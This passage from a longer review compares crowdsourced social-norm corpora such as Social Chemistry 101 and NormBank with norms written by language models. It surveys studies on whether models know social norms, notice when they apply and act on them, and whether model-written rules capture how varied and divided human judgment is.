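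Velutharambath and colleagues cited two earlier estimates of the share of crowdworkers who use language models. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on them to produce text. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind NORMCRAFT) reported that 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. Neither estimate is specific to norms, and someone who uses a model to fix their grammar may still be giving their own opinion. The closest figure for norms may be the 12% of morals that Wu and Piper replaced because they looked too much like a model's.

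Precautions do not always keep model-written answers out of a dataset. Of the 44 researchers who had seen such answers, 41 had expected them and about 31 had taken steps to prevent them, such as warning workers or disabling copy and paste. After finding them, 25 researchers excluded the answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. Later users of those six researchers' datasets may have no way of knowing that a model wrote some of the answers. Velutharambath and colleagues suggested supervised or laboratory studies for research that depends on people's own views, which would make a new corpus more trustworthy but more expensive.

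Social Chemistry 101, the Moral Integrity Corpus and NormBank are probably better evidence of what their writers thought than a similar collection from 2026 would be, because few of those writers are likely to have used a chatbot. Workers finished the first two before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and NormBank's workers did their part that same year. However, the three corpora are worse evidence of what people think now.

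NormBank is only partly a record of human judgment because GPT-3 generated its behaviors and the menus of roles that workers chose from. Workers could type in their own role, but they did so in only 9% of cases where a condition involved a role. The judgments are still the workers' own, but how often a role appears in NormBank partly reflects which roles GPT-3 tended to generate.

Human entries can also be less independent than they look. Workers writing rules for the Moral Integrity Corpus could search Social Chemistry 101 for examples, so a rule that appears in both corpora may have been borrowed from Social Chemistry 101 rather than thought of separately.

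### Whether anyone has used the corpora as records

No regulator, AI developer or independent auditor appears to have publicly used one of these corpora as a record of what people approve of, so their value as inspectable records is mostly potential. The nearest examples are academic. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* used workers' details to compare models with different groups of people. The papers behind Delphi's original datasets described their workers, which allowed Talat and colleagues to object that the data came mainly from white North Americans. It would be much harder to criticize norms that came from a model so specifically.

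The more basic problem is that inspecting a corpus reveals nothing about a model that doesn't depend on it. A frontier model may have been trained on Social Chemistry 101, but only as a tiny part of its training text. If an auditor found an offensive rule in the corpus and had it removed, the model would probably behave the same way.

Even Delphi, which learned its judgments directly from the Norm Bank, was hard to understand from its data alone. Its error rate on statements about human rights, for example, was highest, at about 6%, for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. Jiang and colleagues found this by testing the model, and reading the Norm Bank would have been a poor substitute. A corpus would be more useful to an auditor if a model had to look up entries and cite them in its answers, because a user could then challenge the entry behind a particular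 answer.

For someone who objects to how a current chatbot behaved, the documents that AI developers publish about their models' intended behavior are a better starting point than the corpora. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are openly prescriptive, and a named company dates and revises each one and can answer for it, so they meet several of the requirements for an auditable record better than the corpora do. But these documents are evidence of what the companies want. Someone arguing that a company's rules were out of step with ordinary opinion would need evidence of what the public thinks. The corpora record what some members of the public thought, though a larger and more recent sample than any of them provides would be preferable.

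## The view that models need better use of norms, not more written norms

The views so far mostly disagree about who should write norms down. Another view is that models need to get better at using the norms they already know. Current models know that people should wait their turn and ask before borrowing things. They go wrong when, during a task, they fail to notice that one of these norms applies, or notice it and don't act on it. If so, a longer list of norms would not help much, whether crowdworkers or a model wrote it.

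*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models should learn to pick out the features of a scene that make a norm relevant, "rather than simply being supplied with more general norm knowledge". *NoRA* (2026), which tests norms in first-person visual scenes, makes the related point that Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and NormBank mainly test what models know about norms in text or how well they reason about stories.

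There is good evidence that models accurately answer direct questions about common norms. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o correctly answered 98.75% of text questions and 92.5% of image questions about five norms. Five norms is a small sample, but *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* supports the same conclusion with 555 scenarios.

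People also seem to rely on more than stated rules. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), appropriate behavior is usually habitual. People lower their voices indoors without thinking, and often enforce norms they could not justify if asked. This suggests that a collection of written rules leaves out much of what people do when they behave well, although a model might not have to work the same way.

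### NormAct

To find out whether models use the norms they know, researchers have to give them a task with some other goal. In NormAct, a planner (a model that turns an image and an instruction into a list of actions) gets an ordinary errand in a simulated scene, such as reaching a trash bin across the road. It can get there by using the crosswalk or by walking straight across. The crosswalk is visible, but the instruction doesn't mention it.

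Zhao and colleagues built 550 of these scenes, 50 for each of eleven tasks. Other tasks include joining a queue, turning off a tap, putting back a mop and staying out of a friend's bedroom. Every scene had at least one solution that reached the goal and respected the norm. The researchers scored only the planner's actions, so it got no credit for stating that it should be polite.

They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene, for a total of 1,650 trials. The planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In 779 trials, almost half, they reached the goal but broke the norm. No planner put the mop back after cleaning the floor or washed the plate after eating, although they reached the goal in more than 60% of those trials.

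Even a vague reminder helped. When the instruction ended with something like "Please follow traffic rules", the planners followed the norm in 43.9% of trials. They must have supplied the details themselves, which supports the claim that they had already learned many of the norms. When the instruction stated the exact rule, compliance rose to 63.8%.

But stating the rule did not solve everything, so noticing the norm is only part of the problem. Planners used the crosswalk properly in 38.7% of trials when told to use it, compared with 37.3% with no guidance. They also became more likely to sacrifice the goal for the norm or the norm for the goal. A model that classified the failures put 21.9% of all trials in this category when the planner had the exact rule, up from 6.8% with no guidance.

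Some of the original gap may also come from how the planners interpreted their instructions. The planners were told to give actions that would accomplish the task, and a trial ended when the planner judged the task done. A planner that stopped after mopping may have taken the request literally. Most people who asked a robot to mop the floor would still want the mop put away, so stopping there is a failure to judge how far the request extends. A model could make that mistake even if it had learned the norm.

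### Looking norms up in NormBank

Zhao and colleagues then tested different kinds of help on one planner, Gemini 3 Pro. For one of these, retrieval, they used the instruction, the visible objects and the location to search NormBank, and added the five best matches to the prompt. Each NormBank entry links a behavior in a setting to the conditions that make it acceptable.

They also tried a human-written description of the scene that pointed out relevant facts, such as a visible marked crossing, without stating the norm. Finally, they trained NormPredictor, a model with only 2 billion parameters, to predict from the scene which norm applied.

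| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Followed the norm | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 77.6% | 19.5% |
| Five NormBank entries | 24.5% | 83.6% | 23.1% |
| General reminder | 43.5% | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| NormPredictor's suggestion | 50.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Scene description | 67.1% | 67.5% | 50.2% |
| Exact rule | 70.4% | 74.9% | 59.6% |

The NormBank entries raised compliance by 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. A one-line reminder to be considerate or follow the rules raised it far more. Oddly, the entries helped the planner reach its goal more often, perhaps because many of them describe what people ordinarily do in a place.

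The scene descriptions worked almost as well as the exact rule. Zhao and colleagues took this to mean that models have more trouble finding the relevant evidence in a scene than accessing general norms. This is probably right, but whoever wrote the descriptions knew the norm and chose the facts accordingly. They asked the planner in the bedroom scenes to consider whether it should go in, and mentioned in the mop scenes that the tool had an original storage place. A description that listed everything in the room would probably have helped less.

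NormPredictor identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and its suggestions more than doubled the planner's compliance. These suggestions and the exact rules are both written norms. NormAct is therefore evidence against giving a model general norms and hoping it finds the relevant one, but it also shows that writing down the relevant norm helps a great deal.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that they tested retrieval on one planner and did not check whether the five retrieved entries were relevant to the scene. They may not have been. A search based on "The floor is a bit dirty. Take a mop and clean it" seems likely to return norms about cleaning floors, but the planner needed a norm about putting things back, and nothing in the instruction would have led the search to one.

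Zhang and colleagues got similar results with text when they tested retrieval against their trained norm generator. On CultureBank, a small model's answers contained the reference norm 81.3% of the time without added norms. When they added the three closest matches from the generator's training data, the figure fell to 45.3% with one search method and 50.1% with another. Many of the added norms were probably irrelevant and may have drawn the model away from what it would otherwise have said.

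### When a written norm helps

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from written norms. Its test, SNIC, has 9,000 short text scenes, each with an ambiguous request. In one, Jordan is cooking and asks Taylor for "the mug" when one clean mug and two dirty ones are nearby. The norm that people should cook with clean tools implies that Jordan means the clean one. If Jordan were cleaning up, the same words would refer to a dirty one.

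Across twelve models, accuracy averaged about 44% when the models had to work out the norm for themselves and 70.5% when the prompt listed the norms. GPT-4.1, the strongest, rose from 59.6% to 99.6%.

Abrams and colleagues concluded that models lack strong knowledge of implicit social norms. Zhao and colleagues saw much the same pattern, in which models did poorly before they were given the norm and better afterwards, but concluded that models have the knowledge and don't use it. Stating a norm would help in either case, so the pattern alone doesn't show which conclusion is right. NormAct's vague reminders are better evidence, because a planner that improves after being told to follow traffic rules must already know some of them.

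SNIC shows that putting a scene into words is not always enough. The models did badly even though the scenes were in text and details such as which mugs in Jordan's kitchen were clean or dirty were labeled. Unlike the descriptions in NormAct, SNIC's scenes include irrelevant objects, such as a calculator and a notebook, so the model has to pick out the relevant details. The models tested on SNIC are also older, so a newer one might do better.

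The scores without the list may also make the models look worse than they are. Abrams and colleagues based the 9,000 scenes on 51 they had tested on people. Depending on the norm, between 31% and 65% of people's responses picked only the expected object, and many others picked it along with something else. By the same strict standard, GPT-4.1's 59.6% might not be far from what a person would score. The list contained the rules the researchers had used to decide which answers were correct, so the test with the list partly measured how well models follow instructions.

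The results for SNIC and NormBank may differ because the relevant norm was much easier to find in SNIC. SNIC's models received a list covering seven norms and two conflicts between norms, and the relevant one was always on it. In NormAct, the search had to find a useful entry among more than 150,000. Supplying the exact rule left nothing to choose. Supplying a norm seems to help most when someone has already done most of the choosing. A larger collection is more likely to contain the right norm, but that norm is harder to find.

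The model also has to be able to use what it is given. The smallest Llama model in the SNIC study, with 3 billion parameters, reached only 26.6% even with the list.

### Norms that no corpus could contain

Many norms are local. *NormGym* gives the example of a new employee at a care home, who has to learn when it is acceptable to change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. These expectations are unwritten and may differ at the next home. A national corpus could not include them all, and a model could not have learned them in training. Three recent studies tested whether models can work out such norms from what other people do.

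NormGym's norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't succeed by guessing what is polite. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a cafe, where six to ten characters move around on a grid. The newcomer has its own errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The 50 hidden norms include using only certain doors and queuing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everybody can see for one turn. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new errands using whatever it has concluded about the norm, with no further chance to learn.

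Claude Opus 5 completed its errand without breaking the norm in 55.3% of test runs, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The errands themselves were easy, since Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals when violations were ignored. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, which suggests that most of its difficulty was in working out the norm rather than following it.

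People reached 88.0%, but this overstates typical human performance because it uses only the best of about four attempts at each of 25 norms. The comparison shows that people can solve the task, but not that the average person would beat Opus 5.

The models learned mainly from their own mistakes, so they usually had to break a norm before they understood it. Their ideas about the norm improved most after they received a red X, less after they saw someone else get one, and hardly at all after they watched others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that it must not come within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this belief even after seeing other characters do so 173 times without penalty, and changed it only after one of its own moves earned a red X.

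In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied communities of models that discuss difficult exam questions. The established members follow a rule, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal". If a newcomer breaks the rule, the others reply "No response." and withhold their reasoning. The newcomer, usually the small model Gemma-3 4B, does better on the questions if it learns the rule, because the others then share their answers.

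Newcomers that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rules, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet. They did better when a model studied the earlier discussions and edited their messages to fit. When Gemma 4 31B did the editing, messages followed the rule about 69% of the time on average. Some of the remaining failures had little to do with understanding norms, since models found it fairly easy to add a symbol but very hard to use a word exactly twice.

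More worryingly, the models copied too much. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star symbol or a particular word. In one case, the model correctly inferred that messages needed a lightning bolt, but also treated the star and two of the other members' pet words as required. The models were no more selective when copying a habit had a drawback, such as opening with a sonnet despite a 200-word limit. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the questions and compliance with the rule both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a drawback.

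Stronger models may be better at telling norms from habits. NormGym took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit as well. The model kept its perfect score on six and never mistook the habit for the norm. However, these norms were already easy for it, and a red X on the offender is a much clearer signal than a refusal to talk.

Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, came closest to ordinary life. They wrote 38 group chats with a model's help, each with a norm that the members follow but never state. In one group, people answer yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". In another, they respond to bad news with a practical suggestion and no sympathy. The model being tested reads 20 to 34 messages, two or three of which demonstrate the norm, and writes the next one. Another model, which is given the norm, judges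 whether the reply follows it.

With no special instructions, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the chats, and none of the other seven models exceeded 36.8%. The researchers then added a short instruction that included the hint that the chat might contain "a repeated local pattern or norm". Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2%, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 81.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 47.4%, while GPT-5.5 rose only from 34.2% to 36.8%.

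This is probably the best evidence that models fail to use norms rather than lack them. The hint did not include the norm itself, yet two models still improved greatly. They could evidently work out the norm from the chat, but they did not do so, or did not act on it, until they got a hint that one existed. This may also partly explain the results in *Reading the Room*, where the added step directed a model's attention to patterns in the earlier messages and the prompt for memory alone did not.

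The scores without the hint are low partly because the researchers discarded any chat in which an earlier Gemini model would have followed the norm by default. With only 38 chats, the margins of error are also wide, often 15 points or more either way. A model might also detect that a group mocks bad news but respond kindly anyway, which the test counts as a failure, though many users would not. *SCENE* (2026) describes a similar test in which the conversation continues, so that a model can learn from how the group reacts to its mistakes.

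### The reply from those who value corpora

People who value the corpora could reply that a failed search is not evidence against the collection's contents. Nobody has set out this reply in full, but *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for it. Caleb Ziems, who led the NormBank project, was on the *EgoNormia* team.

EgoNormia contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what a person should do next in a first-person video. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the person filming has to weigh helping against staying safe. People scored 92.4%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%. Rezaei and colleagues then gave GPT-4o similar examples retrieved from EgoNormia, whose answers people had checked. This raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while random examples raised it only to 41.3%. Random examples would have shown the model the question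 format just as well, so most of the gain must have come from the relevance of the retrieved examples.

A collection that people have checked can therefore help if its entries resemble the situation and the search finds them. NormBank may have failed in NormAct because its entries were unsuitable or because the search was poor, and we can't tell which from the experiment. Someone could find out with fairly little work by having people pick the best NormBank entry for each of the eleven tasks. If the planner did much better with those entries, the problem would be the search.

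EgoNormia also raises doubts about whether models know common norms. Rezaei and colleagues attributed more than 70% of the models' errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. But they chose situations in which norms conflict, so a model could know both norms and still rank them wrongly. They also tested models that are well behind current ones.

Another reply is that researchers cannot score conduct without first saying what the norm is. Every test in this section depends on a written norm. Zhao and colleagues wrote rules for deciding whether a planner had complied, and LoSoNA's judge received the norm in words, with examples. Arbitrary norms are easy to state because the researchers make them up, but someone has to establish that people hold the everyday ones. One planner failed for leaving a plate on the table, for example, though it is not obvious that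 everyone expects a person who has eaten some bread to wash the plate immediately. When Abrams and colleagues asked people about norms as simple as clearing up hazards first, respondents agreed less than one might expect.

This is a good argument for checking norms with people, but doing so requires far fewer norms than the corpora contain. NormAct used eleven norms and SNIC used nine, and both teams wrote their own. A large corpus might have helped them choose norms that more people share, or shown them where people disagree, but neither team reported using one for either purpose.

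## Whether generated rules cover the range of human judgment

Wu and Piper found that readers preferred GPT-4o's story morals to people's, even though GPT-4o's varied less across languages. Generated rules of thumb may be similarly narrow. A model could write an acceptable rule for every situation and still leave out rules that a sizeable minority of people would have written.

### Why acceptable rules can still be too narrow

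Suppose a friend cancels dinner an hour beforehand, and everyone writes one rule about it. The table shows the share of people who write each of three rules. Suppose also that a model can generate all three but favors the common ones, so that its shares are the human shares squared and rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Rule | People | Squared share | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's rude to cancel at the last minute. | 55% | 0.3025 | 73% |
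| You should forgive friends who cancel. | 30% | 0.0900 | 22% |
| It's fine to cancel when you're exhausted. | 15% | 0.0225 | 5% |

If five people each write a rule, the chance that the least common rule appears at least once is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 0.56. If the model writes five rules separately, the chance is only 0.24. These numbers are illustrative, but the squaring can happen in real models. A model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, and lowering its temperature, which controls the randomness, from 1 to 0.5 squares and rescales them.

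A test of acceptability can give a model a higher score for writing a narrower range of rules. Raters who see the model's rules one at a time may accept all of them, because many people hold each one, and may even rate them higher than people's rules. If raters accepted only the rule they would have written themselves, they would accept about 47% of the model's rules and 42% of people's, because the model writes the popular rule more often.

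Wu and Piper's results fit this pattern. Morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini were closer in meaning to a typical person's moral than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. They took this to mean that the models' morals were near the center of the human ones.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) attributes models' lack of variety to training, which first rewards predicting the next word and later rewards what users prefer. In one experiment it describes, players ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices were much more spread out, with a median of 17.

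### Which Americans the models match

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* also compares 11 models with different groups among 100 Social Chemistry 101 workers. The models and workers guessed, on a five-point scale, how many people agree with a rule. A model's error on each of the 400 rules was the distance between its guess and the group's most common guess.

Nine models came closest to workers aged 18 to 29, and the other two to workers in their thirties.

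The results for income were more mixed than the paper's summary suggests, which describes models as closer to younger, higher-income people. Eight models were closest to workers earning $75,000 to $100,000, but GPT-4o and both Gemini models were closest to those earning $30,000 or less. Gender showed no clear pattern, with six models closest to women and five to men. All 11 were closest to workers who had never married and to those without children, but many of these workers were probably also young.

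The results table lists the closest group for each model but not how much closer it was. Dividing 100 workers by age or income also leaves small groups, in which a few people can change the most common answer. The age pattern is consistent enough to take seriously, but the income pattern is weak evidence.

The study also provides little evidence about variety, because its error measure reduces each group to one answer. Suppose 45 of 50 workers chose the same band for one rule, but only 15 did for another and the rest were scattered. A model that picked the most common band would have no error on either rule, even if it could not predict that the second would divide people. A model might also match young adults' answers best and still be able to write the rules that older adults would write.

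The researchers also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Alpha was −0.03 among the workers and between 0.11 and 0.16 among the models, depending on the prompt. The models agreed with one another more than the workers did, but still very little.

### Contested dilemmas

Russo and colleagues measured variety more directly. They sorted their Reddit dilemmas from late 2024 by consensus, the share of commenters who gave the majority verdict.

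The models matched people well when at least 90% of commenters agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from people's by about 34 percentage points for the GPT models and 30 for a panel of several companies' models. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

These gaps are large. When between 50% and 60% of commenters agree, a model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by 40 to 50 points, while predicting an even split for every dilemma would be off by at most 10. The models varied their verdicts somewhat, but far too little to reflect how divided people were. Telling them to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did not help.

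Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They used a model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, and five people reviewed the groupings. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The two top-ten lists shared nine values, so the models differed from people mostly in how heavily they relied on common values.

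The gap looks smaller within individual dilemmas. Russo and colleagues measured the variety of values with normalized entropy, which is 0 when only one value is mentioned and 1 when all values are mentioned equally often. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46.

Their list of values that models neglect is harder to interpret because two results seem to conflict. Inclusivity comes first, and people supposedly mentioned it 41% more often than models did. But values outside the models' top ten made up at least 65% of people's mentions and only 18% of the models', so people must have mentioned those values about 3.5 times as often on average.

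Using a model to label values adds uncertainty, as Wu and Piper's study shows. When GPT-4o labeled story morals using a list of ten standard values, 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the models' morals matched none of them. When Gemini did the labeling, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. With both labelers, human morals fell outside the list more often than the models' did, but the rates differed greatly. Some of the variety in human judgment may be missing from such lists.

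Russo and colleagues were able to make the models more varied. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works in three steps:

1. Calculate how often people mention each of the 60 values when they discuss a given topic.
2. Draw a few values at random, with common ones more likely to come up, and give each a weight.
3. Have the model judge the dilemma in light of those values, then repeat with a new draw for each answer.

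This reduced the average gap between models and people from 22 points to 8. On 300 dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build the list of values, it reduced the gap from 24 points to 11. The share of mentions that went to the models' top ten values also fell, from 81.6% to 51.3%.

On low-consensus dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. Part of that improvement may come from more random answers, since predicting an even split would also do well on these dilemmas. But randomness alone would have made the results worse where people mostly agreed, so it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

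The method shows that a model can give more varied judgments, but only with a large collection of human explanations to indicate how much judgments should vary. Social Chemistry 101 would be less useful for this purpose because most of its rules have only one worker's guess at how many people agree.

### Differences between countries

Models may also make countries look more alike than they are. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 things are, including tax evasion, divorce and the death penalty. They used questions from two international values surveys, in the languages of the original interviews. They averaged ten answers to each question in each language, then combined these averages across languages into a score for each country.

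In the model's answers, Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries were closer to the rest of the world than they were in the surveys. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

Most of this compression came from questions about personal life, such as homosexuality, abortion and casual sex, where the model's answers clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries. On bribery, benefit fraud and similar behavior, its answers were close to total condemnation in every language. But on political violence, which people in nearly every country reject, the model's answers varied much more from country to country than people's did.

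Some of the compression comes from the method. The prompts did not name a country, so the model could infer it only from the language. The surveys used English for 86% of interviews in Kenya and 98% in the United States, so the two countries' scores were bound to be similar, whatever the model had learned about Kenya. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, older model. The study is still a good reason not to expect a model to adopt local norms just because someone writes in the local language.

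*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models could predict survey answers from descriptions of 2,420 groups across 59 countries. Each group was defined by country and by traits such as age and income. Models were more accurate for richer and more technologically advanced countries. Adding information to the prompt often improved accuracy and made it more even across countries. Further training on preference data did not consistently do either.

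Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean compression, because a model could be wrong about a poorer country by exaggerating how different it is. Jian and colleagues' results therefore show that some populations are at greater risk of misrepresentation, but not that models make them all sound alike.

### Asking for the spread of opinion

Much of this evidence is open to a good objection. Russo and colleagues prompted models for verdicts and treated repeated answers as if they came from different people. But a model may give the same verdict each time and still be able to predict that people would disagree. If so, researchers should directly prompt it to estimate the distribution of opinion.

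The way researchers ask seems to matter, even with recent models. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 survey questions, naming one of 13 countries each time. GPT-5.4's average distance from the country's survey answers, where 0 means identical, was 0.313 when it answered as a person from that country and 0.270 when it predicted what such a person would answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B also came closer when predicting, but the choice of prompt made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

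Most of the improvement came on topics such as religion and gender roles. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. Wedgwood and colleagues found that models can predict a country's opinion better than they can role-play it. Because the study asked for a single answer each time, it doesn't show whether models can also predict how divided the country is.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested that. They had 727 Americans, representative of the population by age, gender and ethnicity, rate 144 short moral scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They also used questions about family values from a survey of 32 countries. They compared several ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model, including three simple ones:

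- *Repeated sampling*: ask the same question 500 times and count the answers.
- *Mean and spread*: ask for the average human answer and its standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically fall from the average, and build a bell-shaped distribution from them.
- *Shares*: ask what proportion of people would choose each answer.

The table shows how far each result was from people's answers. A score of 0.54 means 54% of the answers would have to change for the two distributions to match.

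| Model and questions | Repeated sampling | Mean and spread | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, moral scenarios | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini, moral scenarios | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-3-32B, moral scenarios | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1, family values | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, family values | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Asking directly worked better in every case, and for GPT-5 it halved the error. Memorization is unlikely to explain this, because half of the moral scenarios were new and the results held up on those alone. The family survey also came out after the two models' training data ended.

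The comparison was slightly unfair to repeated sampling on the moral scenarios, because the prompt asked for the model's own rating instead of a typical person's. But for family values, the prompt told the model to answer as a randomly chosen participant, and repeated sampling did about as badly. Giving Llama the details of real participants and having it role-play them reduced its error to 0.37, but asking it for the shares still produced a lower error.

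The models predicted average ratings much better than disagreement. GPT-5's ratings had a 0.97 correlation with people's average ratings, which is consistent with what *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* found about average opinion. Its estimates of how much people's ratings varied had only a 0.53 correlation with the actual variation, which is useful for a rough picture of opinion but not good enough to identify reliably which norms people disagree about.

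Accuracy also varied by country. GPT-4.1 predicted average family values best for the United States and worst for Japan, where its mean squared error was more than three times as large.

All of these tests used numerical ratings or fixed answer choices, and Dillion and colleagues acknowledged that the method might not carry over to open-ended moral reasoning. In a survey, the model only has to estimate how popular each supplied answer is, but to produce rules of thumb it also has to generate the answers. In the dinner example, it might correctly estimate that 15% of people would excuse an exhausted friend if someone showed it that rule, but never generate the rule on its own.

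### How varied the corpora are

Crowdsourced corpora should also be tested for how well they cover the range of human judgment, and Social Chemistry 101 would not do especially well. Its 137 workers, nearly all long-term US residents, wrote an average of more than 2,100 rules each. Much of its variety probably comes from its 104,000 different situations rather than from many people responding to each one.

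The crowdsourced corpus averages just under three rules per situation. In the dinner example, three people writing independently would include the least common rule only 39% of the time. The model would have about the same chance of including it after writing nine rules, and the extra six would cost almost nothing. Generating more rules can therefore make up for some narrowness, as long as the model has some chance of writing the missing rule. It doesn't correct the proportions, so a reader of the model's rules would still underestimate how many people hold the minority view.

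The rules one worker writes for a situation are not independent. Workers could not repeat an idea, which encouraged variety, but a worker might never think of a rule that someone with a different background would write first. Requiring rules to apply beyond the case at hand probably also discouraged judgments that depended on its details.

Rules written by people can be generic even when the instructions discourage it. In their study of film plots, Liu and colleagues told writers to avoid overly generic statements, but average ratings for cultural specificity still ranged from 1.7 to 2.8 out of 5 across countries and types of rule. People's rules scored only about 0.17 points higher than GPT-4o's.

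Social Chemistry 101 deliberately includes rules that pull in different directions, and its agreement labels are meant to mark unpopular ones. Its workers were mostly American, but this may limit its variety less than it seems. Wu and Piper found that the morals people wrote for stories were only 0.011 more similar when the writers shared a language than when they did not, on a scale where 1 means identical, so most of the variety was between individuals. That finding comes from only three writers per language for each story, and some norms certainly differ more by country than the morals of novels do. But it suggests that a new corpus might gain more from asking many people about each situation than from covering more countries with one or two writers each.

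### A comparison that could settle the question

No widely known study compares the variety of generated and crowd-written rules for the same situations. Liu and colleagues collected rules from both people and GPT-4o, but their raters scored one rule at a time. Someone could reuse those rules to count how many different ideas each source produced, although three human writers per film would miss many minority views.

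A better test would use about 100 everyday situations, some from Social Chemistry 101 and some new, in case models have memorized the old ones. Two separate groups of 50 people would each write one rule per situation, supervised so that nobody used a chatbot. A rule that 5% of people would write has a 92% chance of appearing in a given group. The test would need 10,000 human rules, about 3% of the number in Social Chemistry 101.

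Given the same situations, a frontier model would write 50 rules in separate conversations. It would also list all the rules it expected people to write and estimate the share of people who would write each. Other people, who did not know where the rules came from, would group those that meant the same thing. They would first discard unacceptable rules, because poor answers can easily be varied. Two of the small models in Wu and Piper's study varied more across languages than people did, but their morals matched people's less well.

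Researchers would mainly measure how many of the first group's rules the model also produced, and compare that with how many the second group produced. Two groups of people would not match perfectly, so the second group shows how much overlap to expect. Researchers should look closely at rules that 5% to 20% of people wrote, since a model could score well overall by producing only the popular ones. For the older situations, they could also check how many of these less common rules appear in Social Chemistry 101.

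If the model covered the first group's rules as well as the second group did, there would be little reason to pay people to add variety. If it succeeded only when asked for a list, researchers could keep using models but would have to ask for lists. If it missed the same minority rules whether or not it was asked for a list, people would still have to supply them.

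## Who is wrong when a model and a corpus disagree

In March 2026, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* reported six OpenAI models' scores on 100 items from each of three collections. GPT-5 scored 100% on Moral Stories, 82% on ETHICS and 30% on Social Chemistry 101. This is puzzling because the norms in Moral Stories come from Social Chemistry 101, so the model seemed to apply them perfectly in one test and poorly in the other.

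The researchers concluded that models struggle to interpret nuanced social expectations, which would mean GPT-5 was wrong. But a low score can also come from a question with no clear answer or from incorrect labels.

### What GPT-5 had to predict

The three tests involved very different tasks. Each story in Moral Stories has a norm and two actions, only one of which respects the norm, and models chose the better action. In one story, the norm is that it's responsible to keep children safe, and a father who wants a more secure yard installs either cameras or an electric fence. All six models scored 100%, and the researchers acknowledged that the design gives the answer away. For ETHICS, models judged whether a short statement described something acceptable, so guessing would score about 50%.

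For Social Chemistry 101, a model had to match a worker's exact rating of an action on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", with "expected/OK" in the middle. Guessing would score about 20%. If a worker chose "very bad" and the model's verdict amounted to "bad", the model got no more credit than if it had approved.

In the published prompt, the researchers ask the model to reason in steps and then complete the sentence "The action is morally [judgment]" in its own words, but they don't mention this scale. A verdict such as "understandable" has no obvious place among the five levels. Even on ETHICS, which has only two possible answers, their keyword matching could not score hedged verdicts such as "morally questionable".

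It is also unclear whether the model was supposed to judge the situation or the action in the rule. In the researchers' example, the situation is "saying no to being a bridesmaid at a friend's wedding", and the rule is that people are expected to take part in big events in their friends' lives. The label is "expected/OK", which in Social Chemistry 101 describes the action in the rule, taking part. A model that judged the situation would be judging the opposite action, declining.

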